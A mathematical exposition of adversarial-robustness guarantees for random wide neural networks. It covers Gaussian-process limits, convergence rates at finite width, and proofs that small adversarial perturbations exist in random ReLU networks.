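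Because Ψ is never negative, the covariances are non-negative once the signal has passed through a ReLU and another convolution, but they can be negative before that. Suppose the values of an image alternate between 1 and −1 like the squares of a chessboard, and the network has no biases. A convolution with a 1×1 patch followed directly by 2×2 pooling gives zero for this image, so the size condition fails for every positive C. Pooling therefore can't directly follow the first convolution, and skip connections can't start from it.

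In the flattening step, the final image-shaped layer passes through a ReLU, and a separate random weight connects each value to each neuron of the next layer. The argument is the same as for a convolution, and M doesn't change, either here or in further fully connected layers. The published formula for C at this step has an extra factor of √N_f, because it counts every position N_f times instead of once. This error doesn't affect the radius, because C cancels out.

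### An example with two pooling layers

For a 32×32 colour image and a network with 3×3 patches and no biases, we choose the weight variances so that the first convolution gives C = 1 and later weight layers don't change C.

| Step | Operation | Positions | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | convolution | 32×32 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | ReLU, convolution | 32×32 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | ReLU, convolution | 32×32 | 1 | 1 |
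| 4 | ReLU, convolution | 32×32 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | skip connection, adding the output of step 2 | 32×32 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 6 | ReLU, convolution | 32×32 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 7 | 2×2 pooling | 16×16 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 8 | ReLU, convolution | 16×16 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 9 | 2×2 pooling | 8×8 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 10 | ReLU, flattening, output | 1 | 1.41 | 4 |

The formula also gives √(1,024/64) = 4. At a failure probability of 0.1 and ‖x₀‖₂ = 32, the published ℓ1 radius falls from 0.025 to 0.006, and the safe segment falls from 1.96 to 0.90. With the comparison inequality in place of Dudley's theorem, the ℓ2 radius falls from 0.071 to 0.018.

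If the network instead used global average pooling to combine all 1,024 positions into one just before the output, M would be 32. The guaranteed ℓ1 distance would then no longer grow with image resolution, because ‖x₀‖₂ and M both contain √N₀.

M is an upper bound, and the pooling step combines two worst cases by assuming that the change in the input affects all positions in a block equally and that the values at those positions are uncorrelated. In steps 7 and 9 of the example, the values are correlated. If all positions have equal variance, the correlation between any two is at least Ψ(0) = 1/π, because two layers of ReLUs have already made the correlations positive. The variance of a 2×2 sum is then at least 1 + 3/π = 1.95 times what the proof assumes, so each pooling layer raises M by a factor of at most 1.43. This does not show whether pooling makes real networks less robust.

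### Edges, strides, pooling and weights

De Palma and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions that ordinary image networks, including some in their own experiments, don't meet. Most of these assumptions can be relaxed with small changes to the proof.

The theorem assumes that images wrap around, so that the left edge is next to the right edge. Ordinary networks usually surround the image with zeros instead, so a corner pixel appears in only four 3×3 patches, while an interior pixel appears in nine. The size condition has to hold for an image that is zero except in a corner, and the smoothness condition has to hold for a change in the middle, so one layer can raise M to √(9/4) = 1.5. Over several layers, M is at most the square root of the number of paths to the last layer from a central pixel divided by the number from a corner pixel. This bound is 3.4 for ten 3×3 convolutions on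 a 32×32 image, and it grows roughly like the square root of the depth.

The theorem also assumes that convolutions compute an output at every position. In the experiments, two of the residual network's three blocks have a stride of 2, so a convolution computes outputs only at every second position in each direction. With a 3×3 patch, each pixel then appears in one, two or four patches, so M at most doubles, as it does for 2×2 pooling. With a 1×1 patch and a stride of 2, the layer ignores three quarters of the pixels. An image that is zero at every pixel the layer reads has no effect on the output, so the size condition fails unless another path through the network carries the ignored pixels.

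The theorem also assumes that pooling sums values before the ReLU, while one of the tested networks averages them after it. Averaging instead of summing only divides C by the block size. Pooling after the ReLU is easier to handle because the values and their average products are never negative, and M still grows by at most √s. The tested residual network also applies its ReLUs before the skip connection's addition, so the two added terms are no longer uncorrelated, but the √2 bound from above still applies.

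The proof doesn't cover max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block. Yang shows that networks with max pooling still have a Gaussian limit, because the maximum acts on several vectors entry by entry. Both conditions also carry over if the pooling follows a ReLU. When the values in a block change, the square of the change in their maximum is at most the sum of the squared changes, so the distance doesn't grow. The square of the maximum is at least the average of the squares, so the variance falls by a factor of at most s. M therefore grows by a factor of at most √s, as for sum pooling.

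The weights in the hidden layers needn't be Gaussian. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, cite results showing that networks with non-Gaussian or weakly correlated weights can have the same limit. The first layer adds up only 27 products for a 3×3 patch and three colours, too few for the central limit theorem, so the kernel depends on the exact weight distribution. But the argument with A and B needs only symmetry around zero, so M stays the same. Very heavy tails are an obstacle. For one class of kernels, *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (2026) proves that a smoothness condition like the one here holds if and only if the weight distribution has a finite second moment.

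### Activations other than ReLU

De Palma and colleagues write, without giving a proof, that their results "can be easily extended to other activation functions", but how easy this is depends on the activation.

The bound extends easily to the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope a instead of replacing them with zero. It multiplies the average square of a Gaussian input by (1 + a²)/2 and, by the argument with A and B, multiplies the average squared difference by no more than that. M therefore stays the same in every convolutional or fully connected layer. Pooling needs an extra assumption because the leaky ReLU can produce negative covariances. This cannot happen if all the image's pixel values are non-negative.

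For a general activation φ, the dual activation replaces Ψ and gives the average of φ(u)φ(v) for two Gaussians u and v as a function of their correlation. An activation is homogeneous if scaling the input only rescales the output. ReLU and leaky ReLU are examples, since doubling their input doubles their output. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) notes that the kernel formula for homogeneous activations extends to all nonzero inputs. For other activations, the dual activation changes with the variance of the input, so the recursion in *Beyond ReLU* (2025) has to rescale the activation at each layer.

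For tanh, the size condition fails. The outputs of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so the variance of the network's output levels off as the input grows, and no positive C is small enough for every x. Yang gives an exact formula for a close relative of tanh, the error function erf. If the input to each neuron has variance q, the average square of its output is

(2/π) arcsin(q / (q + ½)).

This is 0.46 at q = 1 and 0.94 at q = 100, and it never exceeds 1.

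The guarantee for the ball can still be rescued for a given input. Its proof uses the size condition only at x₀ and the smoothness condition only inside the ball, so we can compute M from the kernel near x₀. For a network with one hidden erf layer and no biases, and a small ball, this gives

M² ≈ 2q / [√(1 + 4q) arcsin(q / (q + ½))].

M is then 1.1 at q = 1 and 2.6 at q = 100. With ten hidden layers, and weight variances that keep q the same in each, these values are raised to the tenth power, which makes M about 2.8 for q = 1 and 14,000 for q = 100. The guarantee therefore depends on the weight variances, unlike for ReLU networks, and a poor choice makes it useless in a deep network.

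GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, is an intermediate case. It approaches the ReLU for large inputs, so its output doesn't level off. Its slope never exceeds 1.13, and the mean square of its output is at least a quarter of the mean square of its input. Both conditions therefore hold for all inputs, but this crude estimate only limits the growth of M to a factor of 2.3 per layer.

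Step activations fail the smoothness condition even for nearby inputs. The reason can be seen in the kernels in *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (2026). For two inputs of length 1 at a small angle θ, the step kernel falls from its maximum in proportion to θ, while the ReLU kernel falls in proportion to θ².

### Recurrent networks, normalisation and attention

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same weight matrix at every step. The usual layer-by-layer proof fails for them because the outputs of one step contain information about the matrix that the next step uses. Given those outputs, the matrix no longer has independent Gaussian entries. Yang derives the matrix's conditional distribution and proves that the limit is still Gaussian. To test the prediction, Yang fed two sentences to 100,000 random recurrent networks with 1,000 neurons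 each, and the joint distribution of the final outputs matched the theory.

Reusing weights doesn't by itself change the bound. In a plain chain of layers, each layer's kernel depends only on the previous layer's kernel, so sharing a matrix between layers doesn't change the output's kernel or M. In a ReLU recurrent network, each step adds a new item and multiplies the contribution of earlier items to the variance by σ²/2. At σ² = 2, all items contribute equally and M is 1. At σ² = 1, the first of ten items contributes 1/512 as much as the last, and M is √512, or about 23.

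Layer normalisation subtracts the mean over all neurons in a layer and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input. Yang shows that both statistics converge to fixed numbers as the width grows. If the normalisation comes before the ReLU, the mean converges to zero, so in the limit the layer only divides by a positive number that depends on the input. In a fully connected ReLU network without biases or skip connections, this division rescales the output without changing its sign, so the labels and the guarantee are the same as without normalisation.

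Batch normalisation is harder to handle. It uses the mean and standard deviation of each neuron over a batch of B inputs, so the label of one image depends on the others in the batch, and an adversary could change it by altering a different image. Yang proves a Gaussian limit for fixed B, but no normalised value can exceed √(B − 1), which is 5.6 for a batch of 32, so the size condition fails for large inputs as it does for tanh. None of the networks De Palma and colleagues tested use batch normalisation.

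The largest gap concerns attention, the central component of transformers. An attention layer replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average over all the items. The weights are computed from similarity scores, which are dot products between two random transformations of the items, called queries and keys. In practice, the layer divides each dot product by √n, where n here is the length of these vectors. Sakai and colleagues prove that with this scaling and a finite number of attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), the output of a wide random attention layer isn't Gaussian, because the scores stay random even at infinite width. The output is Gaussian only when the scores are held fixed, so the theorem for Gaussian processes doesn't apply directly.

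There are two ways to get a Gaussian limit for attention, and both depart from practice. One is to let the number of heads go to infinity, though real transformers typically have between 1 and 128. The other, which Yang's theorem covers, is to divide the scores by n instead of √n. According to Sakai and colleagues, the scores then converge to zero, so the layer averages the whole sequence with equal weights. In that limit, attention can raise M in the same way as global average pooling.

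In *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026) prove a version of the master theorem with explicit error bounds at finite width. It covers shared weights, layer normalisation and attention with the 1/n scaling, but requires smoother functions than Yang's theorem. For programs with normalisation or attention, it also assumes that no pre-activation in the limit is an exact linear combination of the others.

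Yang's theorem also doesn't cover networks that use both a matrix and its transpose. It proves convergence only for the outputs at a finite list of inputs, while an adversary can pick any point in a ball. The guarantee holds for the limiting Gaussian process, but applying it to a very wide network therefore requires functional convergence, meaning that the network converges as a whole random function.

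## When a finite network is close enough to its infinite-width limit

The basic limit theorems for wide networks describe a random network's outputs on a finite list of inputs, such as a test set. Ruling out an adversarial example anywhere in a ball requires more, because it means showing that none of the ball's infinitely many inputs changes the label.

### Why finite lists are not enough

Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 equals 1 everywhere except on a uniformly random subinterval of width 1/m, where it dips to −1. For any ten inputs fixed in advance, the probability that the dip touches one of them is at most 10/m. As m grows, the function's values at any finite list of inputs therefore converge to 1, yet for every m the function is still negative somewhere.

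Functional convergence excludes such spikes. It requires that, for every bounded quantity that depends continuously on the whole function over a region, the average for the network converges to the average for the Gaussian process. "Continuously" means that the quantity changes only slightly when the function changes by a small enough amount at every point in the region.

The guarantee for the ball depends on this kind of convergence. If each function in a sequence has a zero in a closed ball, and the functions converge in this sense, the limit also has a zero there. So under functional convergence, in the limit of large width, the probability of a zero in the ball is no higher for the network than for the Gaussian process. If the process has a zero in the ball with probability 0.1, every sufficiently wide network has one with probability at most 0.11, but this result doesn't give the required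 width.

Matthews and colleagues proved convergence for any countable list of inputs, with all hidden layers widening together, possibly at very different rates. This is not enough to control the network's behavior throughout a ball, even if the list comes arbitrarily close to every point in it. Their measure of distance gives the i-th input a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, so a spike that touches only inputs far down the list adds little to the distance. They state that properties such as continuity and boundedness are outside their theory.

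Bracale, Favaro and colleagues (2021), in *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks*, proved functional convergence for fully connected networks with Gaussian weights and a Lipschitz activation, meaning one whose output changes at most in proportion to its input. ReLU qualifies. They combine convergence at finite lists with a bound on how much the network f can vary between two inputs:

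E|f(x) − f(y)|^α ≤ H ‖x − y‖^(n+β),

where α, β and H are positive constants that don't depend on the width. The spike violates this bound. In one dimension, two points 1/m apart differ by 2 with a probability of about 1/m, while the right-hand side shrinks faster than 1/m.

The proof works in any input dimension, but for n = 3,072 it needs α above 3,072, and H then contains a Gaussian moment with about 4,700 digits for every layer. The limit theorem still holds because H stays the same as the width grows, but an H this large gives no useful estimate of the necessary width.

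Hanin proved functional convergence for fully connected networks on every compact set, including every closed ball. The result doesn't require Gaussian weights or a Lipschitz activation, as long as the activation's slope grows no faster than a polynomial. The guarantee for the ball therefore carries over to sufficiently wide finite fully connected ReLU networks.

### Convolution, skip connections and pooling

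For convolutional networks, *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) proves functional convergence on compact sets of inputs, again by combining convergence at finite lists of inputs with a bound on increments. No published theorem appears to prove functional convergence for the whole class of networks in De Palma and colleagues' guarantee, which also includes skip connections and pooling. Yang's master theorem covers all of these layers, but it proves convergence only at finite lists of inputs.

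For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, the missing step is a short proof that the bound on increments holds for every layer type, with a constant that doesn't depend on the width.

- **Convolution after a ReLU.** Given the earlier layers, the difference between the outputs at x and y is Gaussian. Its variance is an average over channels of squared differences in the previous layer, summed over a patch, and the ReLU never increases those differences. The bound for the previous layer therefore implies one for this layer.
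- **Skip connections.** The difference between two sums is at most the sum of the two differences, so the constant grows by a fixed factor.
- **Pooling.** A block has a fixed number of positions, so the same argument applies, to max pooling as well.

Together with Yang's theorem, these bounds give functional convergence for the whole class. Their constants are as large as those of Bracale and colleagues, so they can't be used to usefully estimate how fast the convergence is.

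### How close the network has to be

To get a guarantee at a specific width, we need a distance between the network and its limiting Gaussian process, usually a Wasserstein distance. We pair random draws of the network with draws of the process so that the average difference between them is as small as possible, and that average is the distance. For adversarial robustness, we measure the difference within each pair by its largest value over the ball of inputs the adversary can choose from.

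Suppose this largest difference has root mean square w, in units of the output's standard deviation at x₀. The network keeps its sign throughout the ball unless the process comes within a margin η of zero or the difference exceeds η. In the proof for the ball, the margin adds about 0.8η to the failure probability. The difference exceeds η with probability at most w²/η². Choosing η to minimize the sum of these two terms gives a total of about 1.6 w^(2/3).

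To add no more than 0.05 to the failure probability, w must be at most 0.0054. This requires a width m of about 34,000 if w = 1/√m, but about 10¹⁸ if w = m^(−1/8). The required width therefore depends heavily on both the exponent and the constant in front, which is set to 1 in these two calculations.

### Known rates

*Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) compares the known rates for fully connected networks. The table lists some of them, with the paper's own result in the last row. "Largest error" is the largest difference over all inputs in the set.

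| Inputs | Hidden layers | Activation | What the bound controls | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite list | any number | Lipschitz | error at the listed inputs | m^(−1/2) |
| Finite list with an invertible covariance matrix | any number | Lipschitz | error at the listed inputs | m^(−1) |
| Sphere | one | polynomial | largest error | m^(−1/6) |
| Sphere | one | a single power, such as t² | largest error | m^(−1/2) |
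| Sphere | one | Lipschitz | largest error | almost m^(−1/(8n−2)) |
| Ball | any number | smooth | largest error, including derivatives | m^(−1/8) |
| Any compact set | one | polynomial | largest error | m^(−1/2) |

The covariance matrix in the second row contains the kernel at every pair of listed inputs. It isn't invertible if, in the limit, the output at one input is an exact linear combination of the outputs at the others. A ReLU network without biases has this problem for the inputs x and 2x, because the second output is always twice the first.

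At a single input, the best possible rate is m^(−1), for which Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) proved matching upper and lower bounds in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*. The error over a whole region is at least the error at one point, so no functional rate can be faster than m^(−1). For most activations, the proven functional rates are much slower.

The m^(−1/8) rate for the largest error requires a smooth activation, so it does not cover ReLU. For ReLU, Favaro and colleagues obtain the same exponent on a sphere, but only for the error averaged over inputs. Even when the average error is small, the error can still be large in a narrow region, and an adversary would look for such a region.

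For architectures that aren't fully connected, Agazzi and colleagues give a rate of m^(−1/2), but again only at a fixed list of inputs. Wiederhold and colleagues suggest that their own method could turn this into a functional rate if someone worked out how the constant depends on the number of inputs.

### From a list of inputs to a whole function

Applying a finite-list bound to a fine grid is not a workable way to cover a region, because the bound gets worse as the list gets longer. For N inputs, Wiederhold and colleagues show that, under a condition on the kernel, the total error is at most D√(N/m), where D depends on neither N nor the width m. The width must then exceed the number of grid points. For a small colour image, even a grid with two values per coordinate has 2³⁰⁷² points.

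They solve this by measuring the error per input. The total error is the square root of a sum of squared errors over N inputs, so dividing it by √N gives the root mean square error. The bound becomes D/√m, whatever the size of the grid. Three further steps give a bound on the largest error over a box of inputs.

1. They pair the network and the process so that their values on the grid match as well as possible, and extend this pairing to the functions between the grid points.
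2. They bound the root mean square difference over the box by the one on the grid, plus an error that depends on the spacing. At a fixed width, this error vanishes as the grid becomes finer.
3. They bound the largest difference by a multiple of the root mean square difference. For a polynomial activation of degree r, both functions are polynomials of degree at most r, and such a polynomial can't have an arbitrarily narrow spike. The multiple is (r + 1)ⁿ.

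Every compact set fits inside a box, so the result holds on all of them.

The constant is extremely large, although the rate looks ideal. For a quadratic activation and n = 3,072, the factor (r + 1)ⁿ is 3³⁰⁷², which has 1,466 digits. The width needed to offset it has more than 2,900 digits.

The method also depends on the polynomial activation in two places. First, the condition on the kernel requires its matrix on the grid to have a bounded rank, however fine the grid is, which excludes ReLU. Second, without polynomials, the third step has to use a weaker inequality, which raises the root mean square error to a power of at most 2/(2 + n). Even if that error fell like m^(−1/2), the resulting bound on the largest error would fall only like m^(−1/3,074) for a small colour image with n = 3,072.

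### Absurd widths and realistic ones

The rate for Lipschitz activations on a sphere has the same weakness. At n = 3,072, the exponent 1/(8n − 2) is 1/24,574, so halving the bound requires multiplying the width by 2²⁴⁵⁷⁴, a number with about 7,400 digits. This factor reflects the proof technique rather than the networks' behavior, since the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error and nothing suggests that the actual error falls so slowly.

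For the guarantee in the ball, we can check this directly, because we don't need the network to be close to its limit. Favaro and colleagues use the fact that, once we fix the hidden layers, a network with Gaussian output weights is exactly a Gaussian process at any width. Only its kernel is random. For the one-layer ReLU network without biases, it is

K_m(x, y) = (2/m) [relu(w₁·x) relu(w₁·y) + … + relu(wₘ·x) relu(wₘ·y)].

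The proof for the ball can use this kernel in place of the limiting one, with the size condition checked only at x₀.

The variance at x₀ is an average of m independent terms, and its relative standard deviation is √(5/m), or 4% at m = 3,072. For the distance, let W be the matrix with rows w₁, …, wₘ. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so d(x, y) is at most √(2/m) times the length of W(x − y). A random matrix of this kind stretches a vector by at most about 1 + √(m/n). Dividing by the typical output at x₀ gives

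M ≈ √2 (1 + √(n/m)).

When the hidden layer has as many neurons as the input has values, M is about 2.8. So for a network with 3,072 hidden neurons, the guarantee holds with roughly a third of the infinite-width radius, except in the unlikely case that the hidden layer is unusual. A factor of √2 remains at very large widths because the argument treats the ReLU crudely. Each further hidden layer of the same width multiplies the bound on M by up to 2.8, so the argument works well for shallow networks but quickly weakens with depth.

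### Width before input dimension

De Palma and colleagues keep the input dimension n fixed while the widths go to infinity, and then describe how the radius grows with n. A theorem about m → ∞ at fixed n may therefore not describe a network with m = 1,000 and n = 150,000, even though that network is wide by ordinary standards.

Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm (2021), in *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes*, studied how the necessary width depends on n for networks with one hidden layer and inputs on a sphere. For a polynomial activation of degree r, a width well above n^(5r − 1/2) is enough. For ReLU, their bound on the average error falls only logarithmically with the width. Favaro and colleagues later improved this rate to m^(−1/8).

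The quadratic activation t² is the only case where Eldan and colleagues know the right threshold. The network is then f(x) = x·Ax, where A is a sum of m random rank-1 matrices. If m is smaller than n, A cannot have full rank, but the matrix in the Gaussian limit does, so the two are easy to tell apart. Earlier results they cite show that the network remains far from any Gaussian process as long as n³ is much larger than m. For a small colour image, n³ is about 29 billion, so a network with a width far below that is still far from Gaussian.

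No one builds layers that wide, but keeping the decision boundary away from one input is a much weaker requirement than resembling a Gaussian process in every respect. The calculation for the ReLU network needed a width of order n instead of n³ because it used only the output at x₀ and a bound on how fast the kernel varies.

### Depth growing with width

The limit theorems also keep the depth fixed. If depth and width grow together, the outputs of a plain ReLU network don't become Gaussian.

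Take a fully connected network without biases, with L hidden layers of width m. At a given input, each hidden layer multiplies the output's variance by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. These factors are independent. A standard test for a Gaussian is the average of f⁴ divided by the square of the average of f², which is 3 for a Gaussian with mean zero. For this network it is

3 (1 + 5/m)^L.

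The ratio is 3.15 for 10 layers of width 1,000 and about 395 for 100 layers of width 100. If the depth L grows in proportion to the width m, the ratio approaches 3 exp(5L/m), so the output stays non-Gaussian however wide the network becomes. In that limit, the output is a Gaussian multiplied by a random scale whose logarithm is close to Gaussian.

Matthews and colleagues passed 10 four-dimensional inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the limiting process. At every depth, the difference shrank as the layers widened, but deeper networks of the same width were further from the limit.

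This doesn't by itself bring the decision boundary closer, since rescaling the output changes no labels. The distance to the boundary depends on how fast the output changes relative to its size, and in a deep, narrow network this ratio also varies from one random draw of the weights to the next.

Skip connections can change the limit. Agazzi and colleagues cite work showing that residual networks, which are built from skip connections, converge to diffusion processes as their depth grows. They also cite a result that gives precise conditions under which the order of the width and depth limits doesn't matter. Hanin describes the theory for plain networks as poorly understood when both limits are taken at once, compared with either limit alone.

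### Narrow layers, biases and heavy-tailed weights

A single narrow layer can prevent the Gaussian limit even if all the others are infinitely wide. Suppose one ReLU layer has only 10 neurons. The variance of the output then contains an average over those 10 neurons, and the standard deviation of that average is about 70% of its mean. The ratio of moments stays at 3 × (1 + 5/10) = 4.5, above the Gaussian value of 3. Matthews and colleagues make the same point about deep Gaussian processes, which feed one Gaussian process into another. Their narrow intermediate layers keep the result from being close to a Gaussian process.

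The error bound of Agazzi and colleagues sums 1/√m over the hidden layers, where m is a layer's width. One layer of width 100 adds 0.1 to this sum, more than nine layers of width 10,000 combined, which add 0.09. The narrowest layer's width is therefore a better guide than the average width to how close a network is to its limit.

Non-Gaussian biases also prevent a Gaussian limit, because they aren't averaged away. Hanin notes that, instead of making the biases Gaussian, one can let their variance shrink to zero as the network widens. Many networks avoid the problem by starting with all biases at zero.

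The central limit theorem doesn't apply to heavy-tailed weights with infinite variance. If the output weights follow a Cauchy distribution, their average over m neurons has the same Cauchy distribution for every m, because a few very large weights dominate it. Sums of this kind converge to stable distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian and the Cauchy. *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) studies the wide limits of networks with such weights and how fast they converge. Outside the Gaussian case, the output has infinite variance, so K(x, x) doesn't exist and the size and smoothness conditions can't be stated.

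## Proofs that small adversarial perturbations exist in random networks

The lower bound doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example exists nearby. Proofs that nearby adversarial examples exist use other arguments. None of these proofs relies on the Gaussian limit, and those about random networks assume that the network has no biases.

### When the data alone are enough

The older proofs make assumptions about the inputs instead of the network. Suppose the inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius √n, and a classifier gives each of two labels to half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the fraction of points within any given distance of the boundary is smallest when the two halves are hemispheres. The distance from a random point to the edge of its hemisphere is distributed approximately like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian, so 95% of points lie within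 about 2 of the edge. For n = 3,072, the radius is 55, so this distance is 3.5% of the input's length. Even if one label covers only 1% of the sphere, 95% of all points lie within about 4 of the region with that label.

Montanari and Wu attribute increasingly sophisticated versions of this argument to 2018 papers by Gilmer, Shafahi, Fawzi and their colleagues. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) writes that the results of Fawzi and colleagues and of Mahloujifar and colleagues cover spheres, balls and cubes, and that Shafahi and colleagues extend them to data from certain generative models. The results hold for any classifier, as long as no label is too rare. But the inputs have to be spread out over a high-dimensional space, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images.

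Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, also object that the isoperimetric argument, by showing that every classifier is vulnerable, applies only to tasks that have no robust classifier. People recognise images without being fooled in this way, so the interesting tasks are those that some classifier can solve robustly. For example, if all inputs lie close to one of two distant points, a robust classifier is easy to build and the isoperimetric argument doesn't apply. Their theorem holds for any fixed input, so it covers most inputs from any distribution, including the one in this example.

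The isoperimetric argument also doesn't explain why adversarial examples are so easy to find. As Montanari and Wu point out, it proves that they exist, but in practice a single step along the gradient often reaches one.

### Why one short step is enough

The gradient ∇f(x) lists the rates at which the output changes with each input value, and moving against it lowers the output fastest. For an input of length √n, three facts together guarantee an adversarial example:

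1. The output f(x) is at most of constant size.
2. The gradient at x has at least constant length.
3. Within a distance of 2|f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ from x, the gradient changes by at most a third of its length.

Suppose f(x) is positive, and we move a distance of 2f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ against the gradient. If the gradient stayed the same, the output would go from f(x) to −f(x). By the third fact, the actual output differs from −f(x) by at most ⅔f(x), so it ends between −5f(x)/3 and −f(x)/3, and the label flips. The step has constant length, about 1/√n of the length of x.

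The first two facts can be checked directly for the one-layer ReLU network of the first section. The output has variance 1. The gradient is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, which are about half of the m neurons. Each active neuron adds about 2/m to the gradient's expected squared length, for a total of 1.

In a random fully connected ReLU network without biases, of any width and depth, the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of the projection of x onto a random line, unless some layer has no active neurons. This sharper result follows from a lemma in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021). Reversing the signs of all the weights into a neuron switches it between active and inactive at x but doesn't change the distribution of the weights. The gradient at x therefore has the same distribution as if an independent coin flip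 decided whether each neuron is active, so its direction is uniformly random. Without biases, the network also satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so the ratio is the length of the projection of x onto the gradient's direction.

If we approximate the network by its gradient at x, the estimated distance to the boundary therefore has exactly the same distribution as for a random linear classifier. Only the third fact, that the approximation holds near x, depends on the architecture.

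Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, explain why a single gradient step is enough for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. The second derivative of the output is of order 1/n along a fixed direction and, up to logarithms, of order 1/√n along the worst one. Moving a distance R therefore changes the gradient by at most about R/√n, which is negligible when R is much smaller than √n. The function may be very complicated over distances comparable to √n, but the adversary doesn't have to move that far.

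With ReLU, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Moving x a distance R in a fixed direction turns it by an angle of about R/√n and switches a fraction R/(π√n) of the neurons. For n = 3,072 and R = 2, 1.1% of the neurons switch and the gradient changes by about 15% of its length. The adversary's direction depends on the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the change over the whole ball using a finite grid of points. The gradient can jump between two grid points no matter how close they are, so very short distances need a separate argument.

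Bubeck and colleagues also note that the same proof works for a step along the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all neurons, a direction that doesn't depend on the input. About half of the neurons are active at any input, so this direction makes an angle of about 45° with the gradient, and the step has to be about 1.4 times as long as one along the gradient. A single perturbation, added or subtracted, can therefore flip the labels of most inputs of a given length.

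### Which widths the proofs allow

Daniely and Schacham proved the first theorem of this kind, for ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. With high probability, the distance to an adversarial example is at most of order ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof only requires the gradient's norm to stay above some constant throughout a small ball; the gradient itself can change substantially. The adversary follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one step, and the output falls steadily until it changes sign. The narrowing keeps the gradient from vanishing because a random matrix from a wide layer to a much narrower one can still produce every output direction after the columns of all inactive neurons are deleted.

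Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the layers don't need to narrow for small adversarial perturbations to exist. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for networks with one wide hidden layer and showed that a single gradient step is enough to find such a perturbation. For smooth activations, the width m can be any size subexponential in the input dimension n. For ReLU, m must be at least of order n ln² n, and n/ln n must be at least of order ln⁴ m, which allows widths up to about exp(n^0.24). Even with all unspecified constants set to 1, both ReLU conditions can hold only when n is above roughly 2.4 million. The theorem is asymptotic in n, so it doesn't formally cover small images.

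Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that the smallest of n and the layer widths exceeds a power of the logarithm of the largest. Their proof also uses grids. The image of a ball in a later layer has no more dimensions than the narrowest layer before it, so a new grid at each such bottleneck needs far fewer points. For L hidden layers, the exponent on the logarithm in the proof is 240L. With one hidden layer and the remaining constants set to 1, the smallest width that satisfies the condition has about 780 digits. This number comes from the proof technique, and nothing suggests that narrower networks are safer.

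Both results also limit how wide the network can be. Montanari and Wu find this puzzling because it would suggest that exponentially wide networks might be more robust than merely wide ones, even though both generalise similarly. They remove the limit by conditioning only on the information about the weights that the attack uses. Which neurons are active at x depends on the first weight matrix W only through the product Wx. Given that product, the part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to x is still Gaussian and independent of everything known so far. This lets them calculate the joint distribution of the outputs at x and at the attacked input. The function has to be nearly linear only along the line between these two points, so they don't need a grid over the ball.

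Their theorem holds for any fixed depth, with all widths growing at any rate as n grows. The activation must be continuous and not constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. The success probability approaches 1 if the step length grows with n, however slowly. They give an explicit bound on the failure probability only for one hidden layer and a Lipschitz activation.

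The length of the input x matters for activations other than ReLU. Montanari and Wu give the example of relu(t − 1), which is zero until t exceeds 1. If x is much shorter than √n, almost all neurons receive values far below 1, so a small perturbation has no effect.

### Why the depth has to stay limited

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that very deep networks can be free of adversarial examples. Suppose a ReLU network has L ≥ n³ hidden layers whose common width is between (Ln)²⁰ and exp(√L). For large n, with probability at least 0.9, the output varies over the unit sphere by at most a fraction of order √(ln n/n) of its value, so every input gets the same label.

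In the infinite-width kernel, a ReLU layer turns a small angle θ between two inputs into about θ − θ²/(3π). After many layers, the angle is close to 3π/L, unless it started much smaller. Two given inputs then have different labels with probability about 3/L, or 3% for 100 layers.

The gradient doesn't shrink relative to the output, so the function is still steep, but only over short distances. It is nearly linear up to a distance of about 3π√n/L, beyond which differences in its output level off. For a step of length 1 to stay well within this range, L must be much smaller than 3π√n, which is about 520 for a small colour image. This is a rough estimate for infinite width. Bartlett and colleagues do not determine how the sensitivity declines between constant depth and depth that grows like a power of n.

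If a deep network still gives each label to a fixed fraction of the sphere, the isoperimetric argument guarantees adversarial examples for most inputs. Montanari and Wu expect a single gradient step to find them less reliably as depth increases, because the function becomes rougher.

### Convolution and rotations of the channels

In a fully connected network, the first layer's random weights have no preferred direction, so rotating the input doesn't change the distribution of the output. In a convolutional network, most rotations of the whole image do change it, because a convolutional layer treats different positions differently. Daniely therefore applies the same c×c rotation to every pixel, where each pixel is a vector of c channel values. This leaves the output distribution unchanged, because it affects the first layer in the same way as drawing new filters from the same distribution.

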